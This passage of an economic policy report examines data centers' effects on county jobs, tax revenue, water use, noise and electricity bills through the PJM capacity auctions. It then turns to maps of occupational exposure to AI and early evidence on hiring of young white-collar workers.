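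Foreign growth, G, is the same number for every county in any one period, so multiplying by it only changes the scale. The estimates are therefore valid only if the two exposure measures are unrelated to other causes of growth, and the college share probably is related to them. Counties with large urban college populations in 1980 were well placed to attract software companies, banks and hospitals, and many would have grown without any data centers.

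The college share is also the stronger predictor of data-center revenue. Its coefficient is about 40 times its standard error, compared with about 8 times for fiber distance. When Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same state, the employment gain fell to 2.6% and was no longer statistically significant, while the house price increase remained significant. When they replaced revenue with whether a county ever had a data center, the estimate implied about 19% more employment, which is hard to believe for buildings with so few workers.

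In a revised version, Alvarez and colleagues replace the college share with an instrument based on terrain that made long cable routes cheap to build and on access points into the fiber network. They report that the new instrument does not systematically predict how counties did before the modern expansion of data centers, which is the most important test of whether it avoids the college share's weakness. They still find gains in employment, income and house prices. The new design is more convincing, but the cheap routes often follow railroads, which could also attract warehouses and factories.

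| Study | Comparison | Employment | Wages | House prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hicks | Texas counties with and without new data centers | No detectable net gain; about 195 jobs in nonresidential building | — | — |
| Yue and Zeng | Counties before and after a first opening, against similar counties | +3.5% | +5% | — |
| Bahar and Wright, May | Weighted mix of counties without a large data center | +4–5% | +3% | No clear change |
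| Brookings, August | Places with canceled projects | About 100–200 jobs | No change | +2–5% |
| Alvarez and colleagues, May | Counties with different exposure to fiber and 1980 college population | +3.9% per unit of log revenue | +5.9% in total wages | +18 points |

These studies mostly describe data centers from before the AI boom. The data in Alvarez and colleagues' May version stop in 2020. Bahar and Wright's employment data stop in 2024, so their six-year estimates can include only data centers that opened by 2018. Bahar and Wright say a modern hyperscale campus draws 100 to 500 megawatts. The gas plant in the original Stratos plan in Utah would have supplied 18 times the upper figure.

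A much larger campus should keep construction crews busy for longer, but it may not need many more permanent workers per billion dollars invested. The estimates of permanent jobs are therefore more likely to be useful for AI campuses than the estimates of construction work, though nobody has had time to test either. According to JLARC, AI training can take place far from customers, so more projects may go to remote counties, where Yue and Zeng found the smallest gains.

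### Loudoun County's budget

For many host counties, tax revenue is a better reason than jobs to want a data center. Loudoun County, Virginia, a suburb of Washington, D.C., has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers. They paid $733 million in property taxes there in 2024, a third of the county's total, according to *How do data centers benefit the state's economy?*, a handout promoting the industry to Minnesota legislators. Straight Arrow reports that the county now attributes nearly half of its property tax revenue to the industry.

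Data centers fund a smaller share of the whole budget because the county has other income. JLARC put their share of local revenue at 31% in fiscal 2023. In early 2025, the county administrator said that data centers generated 38% of general fund revenue, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*.

Loudoun taxes data-center equipment at $4.15 per $100 of value and real estate at $0.805. Equipment valued at $100 million therefore brings in $4.15 million a year, as much as about 740 houses worth $700,000 each. Unlike houses, the equipment adds no students to the county's schools, and the few people who run it add little traffic. Local officials told JLARC that data centers cost them less in services than industries with more workers.

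Homeowners have received much of the benefit. Loudoun has lowered residential real estate taxes by 38% since 2010, and Hicks told Straight Arrow that the owner of a median-priced home saves more than $3,000 a year. Rising home values can still increase tax bills. Blue Ridge Leader reported that the average homeowner would pay about $141 more in 2026 at an unchanged tax rate, so the county cut its vehicle tax to compensate.

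This income has made the county depend heavily on one industry. Data centers account for 71% of the value of business property, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), which describes the tax base as having "extreme imbalances." County departments' spending grew by an average of 10% a year between fiscal 2023 and 2027, up from 8% in the previous five years. The latest budget adds 234 staff positions and $105 million for schools. These commitments continue every year, but the revenue depends on when a few companies replace their servers. If data centers provide 38% of general fund revenue, a 10% fall in their payments would reduce the fund's revenue by nearly 4%.

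Loudoun created a reserve for this risk in 2023. The budget proposed in 2025 would have fully funded it by adding $47.7 million, according to Mary Scott Nabers' *Loudoun County proposes $4.7B budget for schools, infrastructure* (2025). A reserve can cover a delay in buying servers, but probably not a lasting decline in the industry.

Few places can expect this much money. In the other four Virginia localities with established data-center markets, the industry provided from less than 1% to 7% of local revenue in fiscal 2023. But a smaller amount can still help a rural county substantially through its budget, even if its residents get few of the jobs. Mecklenburg County, Virginia, where Microsoft has a data center, used some of its revenue to build schools. In Richland Parish, Louisiana, taxes from a Meta project paid for teacher bonuses of up to $50,000, according to Straight Arrow.

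### Whether tax breaks change where companies build

Virginia exempts data centers from sales tax on computers and other equipment. To qualify, a company normally has to invest $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay at least 150% of the local average wage. The exemption saved companies $928 million in fiscal 2023, including $683 million that would have gone to the state government. By fiscal 2025, its estimated cost was $1.6 billion, according to Brookings. Loudoun County still collects property tax on the equipment, so the host county keeps much of the benefit while taxpayers across Virginia share the cost.

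GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a George Mason University policy brief, quotes a JLARC estimate that Virginia gets back about 48 cents in other revenue for every dollar of tax it exempts. The head of the state's economic development agency replied to JLARC that the exemption's cost is rising in proportion to capital investment, according to Virginia Business. That is true, but it doesn't show that the exemption caused the investment. In 2026 the legislature kept the exemption, which runs until 2035 and can last until 2050 for the largest investors, and added a temporary tax on data centers' electricity.

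Data center companies told JLARC that Virginia's tax exemption matters when they choose a site, and about 90% of the industry uses it. They benefit from the exemption, so they have a reason to say this. But most states that compete with Virginia offer something similar, so a state that ended its exemption alone could lose projects even if tax breaks do little to increase data center construction nationally.

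Bahar and Wright estimate that state incentives equal about 2% of construction investment in the median hyperscale county and 62% in the median colocation county. They infer that power, land and fiber determine where hyperscale centers go, and that tax breaks may matter more for colocation. A small subsidy could still determine which of two otherwise equally good sites a company chooses. Their figures are rough, because they had to divide statewide subsidy totals among counties. Twelve of the 32 states with these incentives don't disclose the cost.

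In 2020, Virginia tried to steer projects toward poorer areas by lowering the exemption's requirements there to 10 jobs and $75 million in investment. Very few data centers have qualified under the new terms. JLARC points out that many distressed areas lack suitable power lines or large, flat sites.

Local tax rates provide weaker evidence. Governments around Fredericksburg agreed on a rate of $1.25 per $100 for data-center computers, and the region will soon have at least a dozen campuses, according to the Fredericksburg Free Press. But the region is on the Interstate 95 corridor, where most of the industry was expanding anyway. Prince William County instead raised its rate from $3.70 to $4.15, expecting $18 million more in revenue, according to WTOP's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers* (2025). Counties with scarce, well-connected land can probably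 set higher rates than they think. Goetzel, Muro and Methkupally argue in *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* (2026) that competition for large sites has given regions new bargaining power, but that fast, secretive deals produce little lasting benefit.

### Water and noise

Most data centers use less water than people think. About 83% of those in Virginia use no more than a large office building, and the industry accounts for less than 0.5% of the state's water withdrawals, according to GMU CARE. Nationally, 472 large data centers use about 300 billion liters a year, according to the Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026). Roughly three-quarters of that goes to generating their electricity, often elsewhere. The rest, used on site, averages about 115,000 gallons a day per data center.

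The main problem for a local water system is meeting demand on the hottest day of the year, which averages can hide. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li et al., 2026) reports that some planned sites could need up to 8 million gallons a day, about 70 times that average. Many communities lack the spare capacity. Operators can use cooling systems that need no water, but these use more electricity.

Noise affects a much smaller area. About a third of Virginia's data centers are near homes, according to JLARC. A large majority of data centers cause no noise complaints, but some produce a constant low-frequency hum that some neighbors say harms their well-being. The hum is too quiet to damage hearing and rarely loud enough to break a local noise ordinance. A simple decibel limit may not solve the problem, because standard decibel measurements give less weight to low frequencies. Virginia's noise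 ordinances mostly target things like parties and barking dogs, with a maximum civil penalty of $500. Zoning rules could limit low-frequency sound and carry larger penalties, but some local governments told JLARC they weren't sure they had the authority to write such rules.

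## How electricity costs reach people outside the host county

Loudoun County taxes the servers within its borders and uses the money for its own schools and tax cuts. The electricity for those servers comes through the PJM grid, which serves more than 67 million people, according to PJM (2026). Most of those people's utilities buy at least some power in the same markets, so a family in New Jersey can pay more for electricity because of data centers in Virginia without receiving any of the tax revenue.

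Ratepayers are the households and businesses that pay a utility's regulated prices. Data centers can change their bills by affecting the wholesale price of energy, payments for reserve capacity and the cost of new transmission lines. The state utility commission then decides how to divide many of these costs among customers.

### Wholesale energy prices

Power plants offer electricity at prices close to what it costs them to run. The grid operator accepts the cheapest offers first and works upward until supply meets demand. The last plant it needs sets the price that all the plants receive. If data centers push demand high enough to require a more expensive plant, other customers pay the higher price too.

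The increase can be larger near the data centers, where crowded power lines keep cheaper electricity out. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a Columbia University review, cites an analysis linking proximity to data centers with wholesale prices up to 20% higher than in areas more than 150 miles away. Google's charitable arm supported the review.

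PJM's average energy price rose by 50% in 2025, from $33.74 to $50.73 per megawatt-hour, according to the *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. Fuel and related costs accounted for 58.5% of the increase, while average demand grew by only 3.7%. Data centers may have contributed by requiring more expensive plants to run, but higher fuel prices probably explain most of the rise.

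### Payments for reserve capacity

PJM also pays plant owners for promising to be available when demand is highest. It sets the price in an auction, using a forecast of peak demand that includes data centers that have not been built yet. The price, in dollars per megawatt-day, is what an owner receives for keeping one megawatt available for one day.

For a household that uses 3 kilowatts at the time of peak demand, or 0.003 megawatts, a simple estimate of the yearly cost is

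annual cost = 0.003 × price per megawatt-day × 365

At the 2024/25 price of $28.92, this comes to about $32 a year. At the 2025/26 price of $269.92, it comes to about $296 a year, or $22 more a month.

The table applies this formula to the last five main auctions. Prices and total costs come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Data-center costs come from the monitor's annual report and Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). Each delivery year starts in June.

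| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Cost due to data centers | Cost for a 3-kilowatt household |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | — | $32 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | $296 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | $360 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | $365 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | $356 |

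Bills vary partly because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts and don't pay the auction price for all their capacity, so PJM warns that its totals overstate what customers pay. The jump in 2025/26 also looks larger because the auction began to include Dominion's territory in Virginia, which had arranged its own capacity until then. Bills can differ even among customers who depend on the same auction. When the price rose again for 2026/27, many Maryland households faced slightly higher costs, but Baltimore Gas and Electric's customers could expect a slight decrease after credits, according to *Data center power demands drive record power auction prices*, a notice from the state's consumer advocate.

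To estimate the effect of data centers, Monitoring Analytics recalculated each auction without them. The 2025/26 auction would have cost about $5.4 billion instead of $14.7 billion. The difference is 63% of the auction's total cost, not 63% of the increase from the year before. *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (Wiser, 2025) lists the monitor's estimates that data centers raised the auction's revenue by 174% and that three other changes, including a new method of rating how much PJM can rely on each plant, raised it by between 23% and 118% each. These percentages can't be added together because the effects overlap. When supply is this tight, removing any one of the causes could lower the price sharply.

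The cost due to data centers then fell, even though expected demand from new data centers rose from 4,654 megawatts in the 2025/26 auction to 16,436 megawatts in the 2028/29 auction. The likely reason is a price cap that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, negotiated with PJM. Once the price reaches the cap, more data centers can't raise it, but they can worsen the shortage. The July 2026 auction ended 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM needs to meet its reliability standard. Without the cap, the price would have been $554.72, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. At that price, the 3-kilowatt household would have paid $607 instead of $356.

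New power plants and upgrades provided only 525 of the 138,318 megawatts that PJM bought in July, so nearly all the money will go to owners of existing capacity. High prices are supposed to attract new plants, but in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) argue that obstacles outside the market prevent companies from building fast enough.

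Customers may also pay for demand that never arrives. PJM's market monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the costs in the December 2025 auction to data centers, and about $6.2 billion of that was for data centers not yet built, according to Utility Dive. In November 2026, the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

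Capacity still makes up less of the wholesale cost of power than energy does. In the first half of 2026, the total wholesale cost was $114.50 per megawatt-hour, up from $76.16 a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics calculates that it would have been $103.40 without data centers' effect on the capacity auctions. The difference of $11.10 is less than a third of the increase. The calculation leaves out anything data centers added to energy and transmission costs, so their full effect could be larger.

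### Power lines and the division of costs

A data center may pay for its own substation, but supplying it can also require new high-voltage lines elsewhere on the grid. Utilities often classify those lines as improvements to the whole system, so they can bill all their customers for the lines. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 utilities charged ratepayers in seven states in the PJM grid region $4.3 billion for transmission projects that connect data centers.

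Texas has its own grid and no capacity auction, so it offers a useful comparison. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled the effect of 371 announced data center projects that would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, residential costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about $16 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for 32%. Allowing new gas plants near the data centers reduced the increase to 0.92 cents, while exempting data centers from sharing transmission costs raised it to 1.87 cents. These estimates assume that the announced projects are built, and some probably won't be.

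State utility commissions set rates by first calculating the total revenue a utility may collect. They multiply the value of the utility's equipment by an allowed rate of return, then add expenses such as fuel, maintenance and taxes. They divide this total among residential, commercial and industrial customers, and can favor one group over another. Some data centers instead pay special prices set in confidential contracts. If such a price is below the cost of serving the data center, other customers may have to make up the difference.

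Residential rates normally apply across a utility's whole territory, so a family next to a data center pays the same rate as one a hundred miles away with the same utility. This makes a data center's effect on rates hard to detect by comparing nearby places. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) found only "weak, mixed, and small" evidence that data centers had raised household bills locally. That is good evidence against a large local increase, but it can't rule out an increase shared across the region. County-level price estimates such as those of Alvarez and colleagues have a similar limitation.

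### When new demand lowers bills

New demand can also lower bills, by spreading fixed costs such as the upkeep of poles and wires over more sales. Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, for an average of 10 cents each. A data center then buys another 1 billion. If serving it costs $50 million, the average falls to about 9.5 cents. If serving it costs $200 million, the average rises to about 10.9 cents. The average falls only when

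ΔC / ΔQ < C / Q

where C is the original cost, Q is the original sales, and ΔC and ΔQ are the increases in each. In a wholesale market, ΔC also includes the higher prices that everyone else pays for power they were already using. A fairly small increase in demand can therefore be very expensive for other customers when supply is scarce.

Wiser, a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that between 2019 and 2024, inflation-adjusted electricity prices generally fell in the states where demand grew fastest, by more than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour in the highest-growth states. In North Dakota, New Mexico and Nebraska, demand grew quickly and prices fell, partly because cheap energy was plentiful. Nationally, most of the increase in costs came from maintaining existing equipment, so higher sales helped spread those costs over more electricity. But the comparison doesn't show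 that growth lowered prices, because companies also choose places with cheap power.

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) uses an instrumental variable to estimate that a 10% increase in data-center capacity lowered average residential prices by about 0.4% between 2015 and 2024, but warns that supply shortages could reverse the effect. By contrast, Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Pays for Growth?* that the arrival of data centers between 2010 and 2024 raised residential rates by 2.1% and average rates by 2.7%. The increases were larger in states with competitive electricity markets and smaller where utilities made better use of their equipment.

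One study estimates the effect of additional capacity, and the other estimates the effect of a data center's arrival. They may also give different weight to places where the effects go in opposite directions. Both end in 2024, before PJM's higher capacity prices took effect in June 2025, so neither can show how much that increase raised household bills.

Data centers are most likely to lower bills where the grid has spare capacity, new power is cheap and the data center pays for its own upgrades. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an estimate that each gigawatt of new data-center demand could lower household bills by 1% to 2% at PG&E, a California utility whose grid runs at 45% of capacity. Bills are most likely to rise where supply is short and utilities buy most of their power at market prices, as in New Jersey. Wiser notes that states where utilities own their power plants have some protection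 from PJM's auction prices.

### Attempts to make data centers pay

Many states are writing separate rates for very large customers. These rates can require a data center to provide collateral, sign a long contract and pay for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less. Oregon passed a law requiring utilities to charge data centers a different rate from other industries, and Delaware paused new connections above 25 megawatts while it developed a separate rate.

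One of the few measured results comes from Ohio, where regulators in 2025 required new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve. Data centers' requests for power then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many were speculative. Fewer speculative requests should reduce the risk of building unnecessary power lines, but the drop doesn't show that household bills fell.

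Another approach is to require data centers to fund or build new power plants. In January 2026, the Trump administration and 13 governors urged PJM to have tech companies bid on 15-year contracts to fund new plants. PJM announced a faster connection process for data centers that build their own generation, and said it might cut power to those that don't during shortages. In August, it asked federal regulators to approve a special auction for new supply. PJM said the plan would work only if states protected households from the costs (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

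Monitoring Analytics wants a separate auction for data centers, with contracts that bind only the data center and the plant owner. If PJM or a utility signed the contract instead, its other customers could have to pay when a data center failed. The proposal would protect households better than a promise to divide the costs fairly later, but PJM would have to stop counting data centers' demand in its regular auctions.

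The companies' March 2026 pledge to pay the full cost of their power has had no visible effect on capacity prices. Prices in the auction four months later still reached the cap, and the monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the auction's cost to data centers. A company can pay its own electricity bill in full and still raise other customers' bills, unless it adds enough supply to offset its demand.

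So far, the price cap has the clearest measured benefit for households. Monitoring Analytics estimates that it cut the cost of the 2026/27 auction by $3.2 billion and that of the 2027/28 auction by $9.9 billion. But the cap doesn't shift any costs to data centers, and PJM warns that it can discourage companies from building the power plants the region needs.

### The November 2025 elections

Candidates in Georgia, New Jersey and Virginia campaigned on electricity prices in November 2025, and Democrats won in all three states. Georgia was the most direct test because its voters elect the commission that regulates utilities. Two Democrats defeated Republican commissioners with more than 60% of the vote, a year after Donald Trump narrowly carried the state. But Georgia isn't part of PJM, and its bills had risen partly to pay for nuclear reactors at Plant Vogtle that the state approved long before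 the AI boom. Turnout was also low, and Atlanta, a heavily Democratic city, was electing its mayor on the same day.

In New Jersey, utility bills had risen by 17% to 20% that June, mostly because of PJM's capacity auction. Mikie Sherrill, the Democratic candidate for governor, promised to declare a state of emergency and freeze rates. Her Republican opponent, Jack Ciattarelli, blamed the increase on the state's clean-energy policies. In Virginia, the Democratic candidate, Abigail Spanberger, said data centers should pay their fair share. Both Democrats won easily, with margins roughly 8 to 10 points larger than Kamala Harris's in their states in 2024.

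Those results don't show how much electricity prices mattered, because other factors also helped Democrats that year. Trump was unpopular, and Virginia has many federal workers, many of whom had lost jobs or pay because of his cuts and a government shutdown. Virginians also usually elect a governor from the party that doesn't hold the White House. Nor does economic voting, which means rewarding or punishing the party in office for economic conditions, explain all three results at the state level. Voters in Georgia and Virginia rejected the party in office, but voters in New Jersey kept a Democrat as governor despite the steep increase in bills.

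In summer 2025, many voters also had yet to connect their bills with AI. Only 28% of respondents to a Heatmap Pro poll blamed data centers for higher electricity prices, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *Rising Electricity Rates*. The figure reached 53% by early summer 2026, a few months before the midterms. Even people who blame data centers may want companies to pay more for electricity without wanting them to slow AI development.

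## Where work is most exposed to AI

A person's exposure to AI at work depends on their job. Programmers and office clerks are highly exposed, while roofers have very little exposure. Researchers score an occupation's exposure either by judging which tasks AI could do or by recording which tasks people already use it for.

### Judging tasks or recording use

The best-known exposure scores based on judgment come from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) describes and adapts their 2024 method. Eloundou's team used O*NET, a government database that breaks occupations down into more than 19,000 tasks. Human annotators and the AI model GPT-4 both rated the tasks, mainly on whether using GPT-4 could halve the time each one takes. By this standard, AI would affect 80% of American workers, and 19% would see an effect on at least half their tasks.

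Anthropic instead records what people do with Claude. In an automating use, Claude completes a task with little input from the user. In an augmenting use, the person works with it, for example by revising a draft or checking an answer. Because Muro and colleagues count automating uses double, an occupation's score in their map is, in simplified form,

e_o = a_o + ½ g_o

where a_o is the share of the work that people hand over to AI and g_o is the share that they do with its help.

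In a hypothetical example, legal assistants hold 20% of the jobs in one county, and programmers hold 20% in another. AI could speed up 60% of the work in both occupations and none of the other work in either county, so each county scores 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12 for what AI could do. Observed scores depend on how workers actually use AI, and use as a helper counts half. If legal assistants use AI only as a helper, for 20% of their work, the first county's observed score is 0.20 × ½ × 0.20 = 0.02. If programmers hand 50% of their work over to AI, the second county's is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10.

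Judged scores can greatly overstate how much AI is used, because an employer may have legal or financial reasons not to use a tool that would save time. Observed scores miss jobs that AI could do but that nobody has given it yet. They also reflect one company's customers, so if programmers prefer Claude to other models, software cities will look more exposed in Anthropic's records than in a competitor's.

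Scores based on judgment agree fairly well with observations of how people use AI. According to Schaal, Eloundou's scores have a correlation of more than 0.7 with records of how people use Microsoft's Copilot, so each explains about half of the variation in the other. Two scores from before large language models, one based on patents and the other on AI's performance in tests, had a correlation of only 0.31, so each explained about a tenth of the variation in the other. Schaal also found that the older scores had no positive relationship with his own new index. A map's date may therefore matter more than whether it is based on judgment or observation.

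The job site Indeed estimated how much AI could reshape work in 386 metro areas, according to Sellers (2026), in *The U.S. metros where AI could reshape work the most, ranked*. It rated almost 2,900 workplace skills and then looked at which jobs employers were advertising in each metro. San Jose scored 59, Seattle 57 and Washington, D.C., 54. The average was about 44, and no metro scored much below 40. Because the scores are based on job advertisements, they reflect the workers employers want to hire, who may differ from the workers already there.

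Before using Anthropic's records, Brookings mapped exposure with data from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. That map showed high exposure in San Jose and Seattle, but also in Durham and Dallas, according to the news site Work Shift.

| Map | Basis for the scores | Examples of high exposure | Examples of low exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brookings, late 2010s | Consultants' forecasts of automation | Kokomo, Indiana | San Jose |
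| Brookings, earlier AI map (Work Shift) | OpenAI data | San Jose, Seattle, Durham, Dallas | — |
| Muro and colleagues | Use of Claude | Manhattan, San Francisco, Boulder | Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming |
| Indeed (Sellers) | Skills in job advertisements | San Jose, Seattle, Washington | Homosassa Springs, Florida; Gettysburg, Pennsylvania |

The newer maps mostly agree on which places are highly exposed, but not on how many workers that involves, so a count of "exposed" jobs means little without the definition behind it. A Washington State agency classifies 30% of jobs in Seattle and King County as exposed, according to The Seattle Focal's *State report* (2026). Brookings also lists King County among the highly exposed, but its figures for such counties go no higher than 19%. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics now has its own classification, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*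 (2026).

### How AI differs from robots and older office software

Industrial robots mostly affected factory work, so the damage was concentrated in manufacturing areas such as the Midwest. A study of commuting zones that Schaal reviews found that one additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Older office software took over tasks with fixed rules, such as bookkeeping and filing. In the decades when these technologies spread, demand fell for middle-skill workers and rose for high-skill and low-skill workers.

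Generative AI can also do work that doesn't follow fixed rules, such as writing code and preparing analyses. In Schaal's index, management, science and engineering jobs are the most exposed, and maintenance, farming and construction jobs the least. The index builds on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often do badly at things people find easy. Climbing a ladder to find a leak takes little schooling but is much harder to automate than many tasks that require a degree.

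According to Work Shift, a Brookings study found that 19 million office-support and administrative workers are the most likely to lose their jobs to AI, rather than just see them change. Most of them are women, and many are lower middle class. Engineers and architects will probably keep their jobs but do them differently.

Software engineers cluster in a few metro areas and raise the average exposure scores there. Clerks and receptionists work almost everywhere, because every county has a courthouse, clinics and schools. The people at greatest risk may therefore be spread much more evenly across the country than maps of average exposure suggest.

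### The Brookings map and the 2024 vote

Muro and colleagues compared each county's exposure with its vote in the 2024 presidential election. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic, compared with fewer than one in five counties nationally. Those 62 counties have 75% of the group's population, so the average Democratic county on the list has nearly twice as many people as the average Republican one.

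The highly exposed Democratic counties include Manhattan, San Francisco, Santa Clara, and Hennepin County, Minnesota, which contains Minneapolis. Between 14% and 19% of workers in these counties are in occupations whose work AI could in theory do, and where people already use AI more to automate tasks than to assist with them.

Exposure varies less among states than among counties. The figure is 13% to 17% in Massachusetts, New York, California and the Washington, D.C., area, and 10% to 11% in Mississippi, Wyoming, North Dakota and Nevada. Nevada ranks last, probably because so many of its people work in hotels, casinos and restaurants. Among the other swing states, Arizona and Georgia are in the top 15 for exposure, while Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin have moderate exposure.

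Arizona and Georgia are also building many data centers, as Bove points out in *AI is primarily a blue state problem* (2026). A politician in New York, which has high exposure but few planned data centers, can talk about jobs without saying much about land or water. A candidate for statewide office in Georgia has to appeal to office workers around Atlanta as well as people living near construction sites. Both groups may be unhappy about AI but want different policies.

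The partisan pattern comes from where people work, not from what they think about AI. Cities have more office jobs and more college graduates, and both tend to go with Democratic votes. Muro and colleagues say they found a correlation, not a cause. Because the correlation is across counties, the exposed workers in a Democratic county could be more Republican than their neighbors. But other research that Muro and colleagues cite found that Democrats are more likely to have exposed jobs and to use AI.

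Muro and colleagues go further and suggest that the bluest counties may become "hotbeds" of agitated voters, but their study didn't measure anxiety. A programmer who uses Claude every day counts as highly exposed, but may be worried about it, grateful for it or both. Determining whether exposure has changed any votes requires other evidence.

### Fewer young workers are getting hired

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no evidence of job displacement across the whole economy in payroll records for millions of American workers through June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations.

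The 19% gap compares young people's employment in exposed occupations with their employment in less exposed ones, so it isn't the share who lost their jobs. For example, if their employment grew from 100 to 110 in less exposed occupations and fell from 100 to 89 in exposed ones, the gap would be 19%, because 89 is 19% below 110, but the actual fall would be 11%. Companies caused the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

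Several results suggest that AI is at least part of the cause. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace their own work, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps workers. The gap also remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology companies or accounted for rising interest rates and remote work. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. They call their results early indicators, not causal estimates.

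Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. They used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August, when new graduates were looking for work. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

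Both findings could be right. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a café instead doesn't count as unemployed, but there is still one fewer young programmer on a payroll. Household surveys also cover far fewer people than payroll records, so they can miss a modest change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys, which is a reason not to treat 19% as precise.

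Studies agree less about pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that companies adjusted employment and not base pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, found the reverse. Across 321 occupations, they report that real wage growth declined by 6.7% after 2023 in those where people use AI heavily, with no detectable change in employment. But an employment effect on people in their early twenties could easily disappear in the total for an occupation. The wage result looks weaker because it is concentrated among low-paid workers, whose pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so its growth might have slowed after 2023 without AI. Edlich and Slok also work for Apollo, an investment company.

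### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labor research group, and RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. It has about 31.9 million such jobs instead of 33.4 million, a shortfall of 4.5% (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to people not getting hired in the first place, which fits the payroll evidence.

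They also caution that AI may not explain the whole decline, because interest rates rose and many companies had hired more people during the pandemic than they needed. The timing supports that caution. In April 2023, ChatGPT was only five months old. Even in May 2024, just 40% of the Texas companies in a Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas survey used AI, according to Smith (2026), in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*. By May 2026, two-thirds did. AI therefore more plausibly explains weak hiring in 2025 and 2026 than the first part of the decline.

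Entry-level job postings provide some further support. Irwin and Brown found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of all postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. In the economy as a whole, the share hardly changed. But the average since 2021 includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, which makes any later year look worse.

The 1.5 million figure is also national. Dividing it among cities by their share of office jobs would only reproduce the exposure map, because it would assume the same shortfall per office job in every city. A job that a company decides not to create is hard to assign to a place, since the company might have filled it in Seattle, Austin or India.

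Slower hiring is politically very different from a factory closure. When a factory closes, people in town know which employer cut the jobs and when. A graduate who gets no reply to 200 applications may blame AI, the economy or the university, and may move back to a parent's house in another county. Any anger could then appear in a place with low exposure to AI.

### Evidence from exposed cities and commuting zones

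Job postings are somewhat lower in highly exposed metros, according to Sellers, but the most exposed places had other problems at the same time. The Bay Area's technology workforce was shrinking after a pandemic hiring boom. Cuts to the federal workforce have hurt employment in Washington, D.C., which ranks third on Indeed's list. Someone who simply compared more and less exposed cities would probably mistake some of the effects of these problems for effects of AI.

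*The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2025) tried to isolate the effect of AI in 722 commuting zones between 2010 and 2021. Huang measured each zone's exposure to AI by combining its mix of industries with a survey of how many companies in each industry used AI. As an instrument for that exposure, Huang combined the zone's 1990 mix of industries with AI adoption in Europe, much as studies of the China shock use other rich countries' imports from China.

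The employed share of the population fell by 1.25 percentage points more in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th, and average wages fell by 3% more. The losses were mostly in manufacturing and low-skill services, and were larger for men than for women.

That is nearly the opposite of what today's exposure maps would predict, partly because Huang measured a different kind of AI. The survey covered five technologies, including machine vision and automated guided vehicles, which move goods around factories and warehouses. The data also end before ChatGPT's release. So a county with many warehouses could score high on Huang's measure but low on Brookings'.

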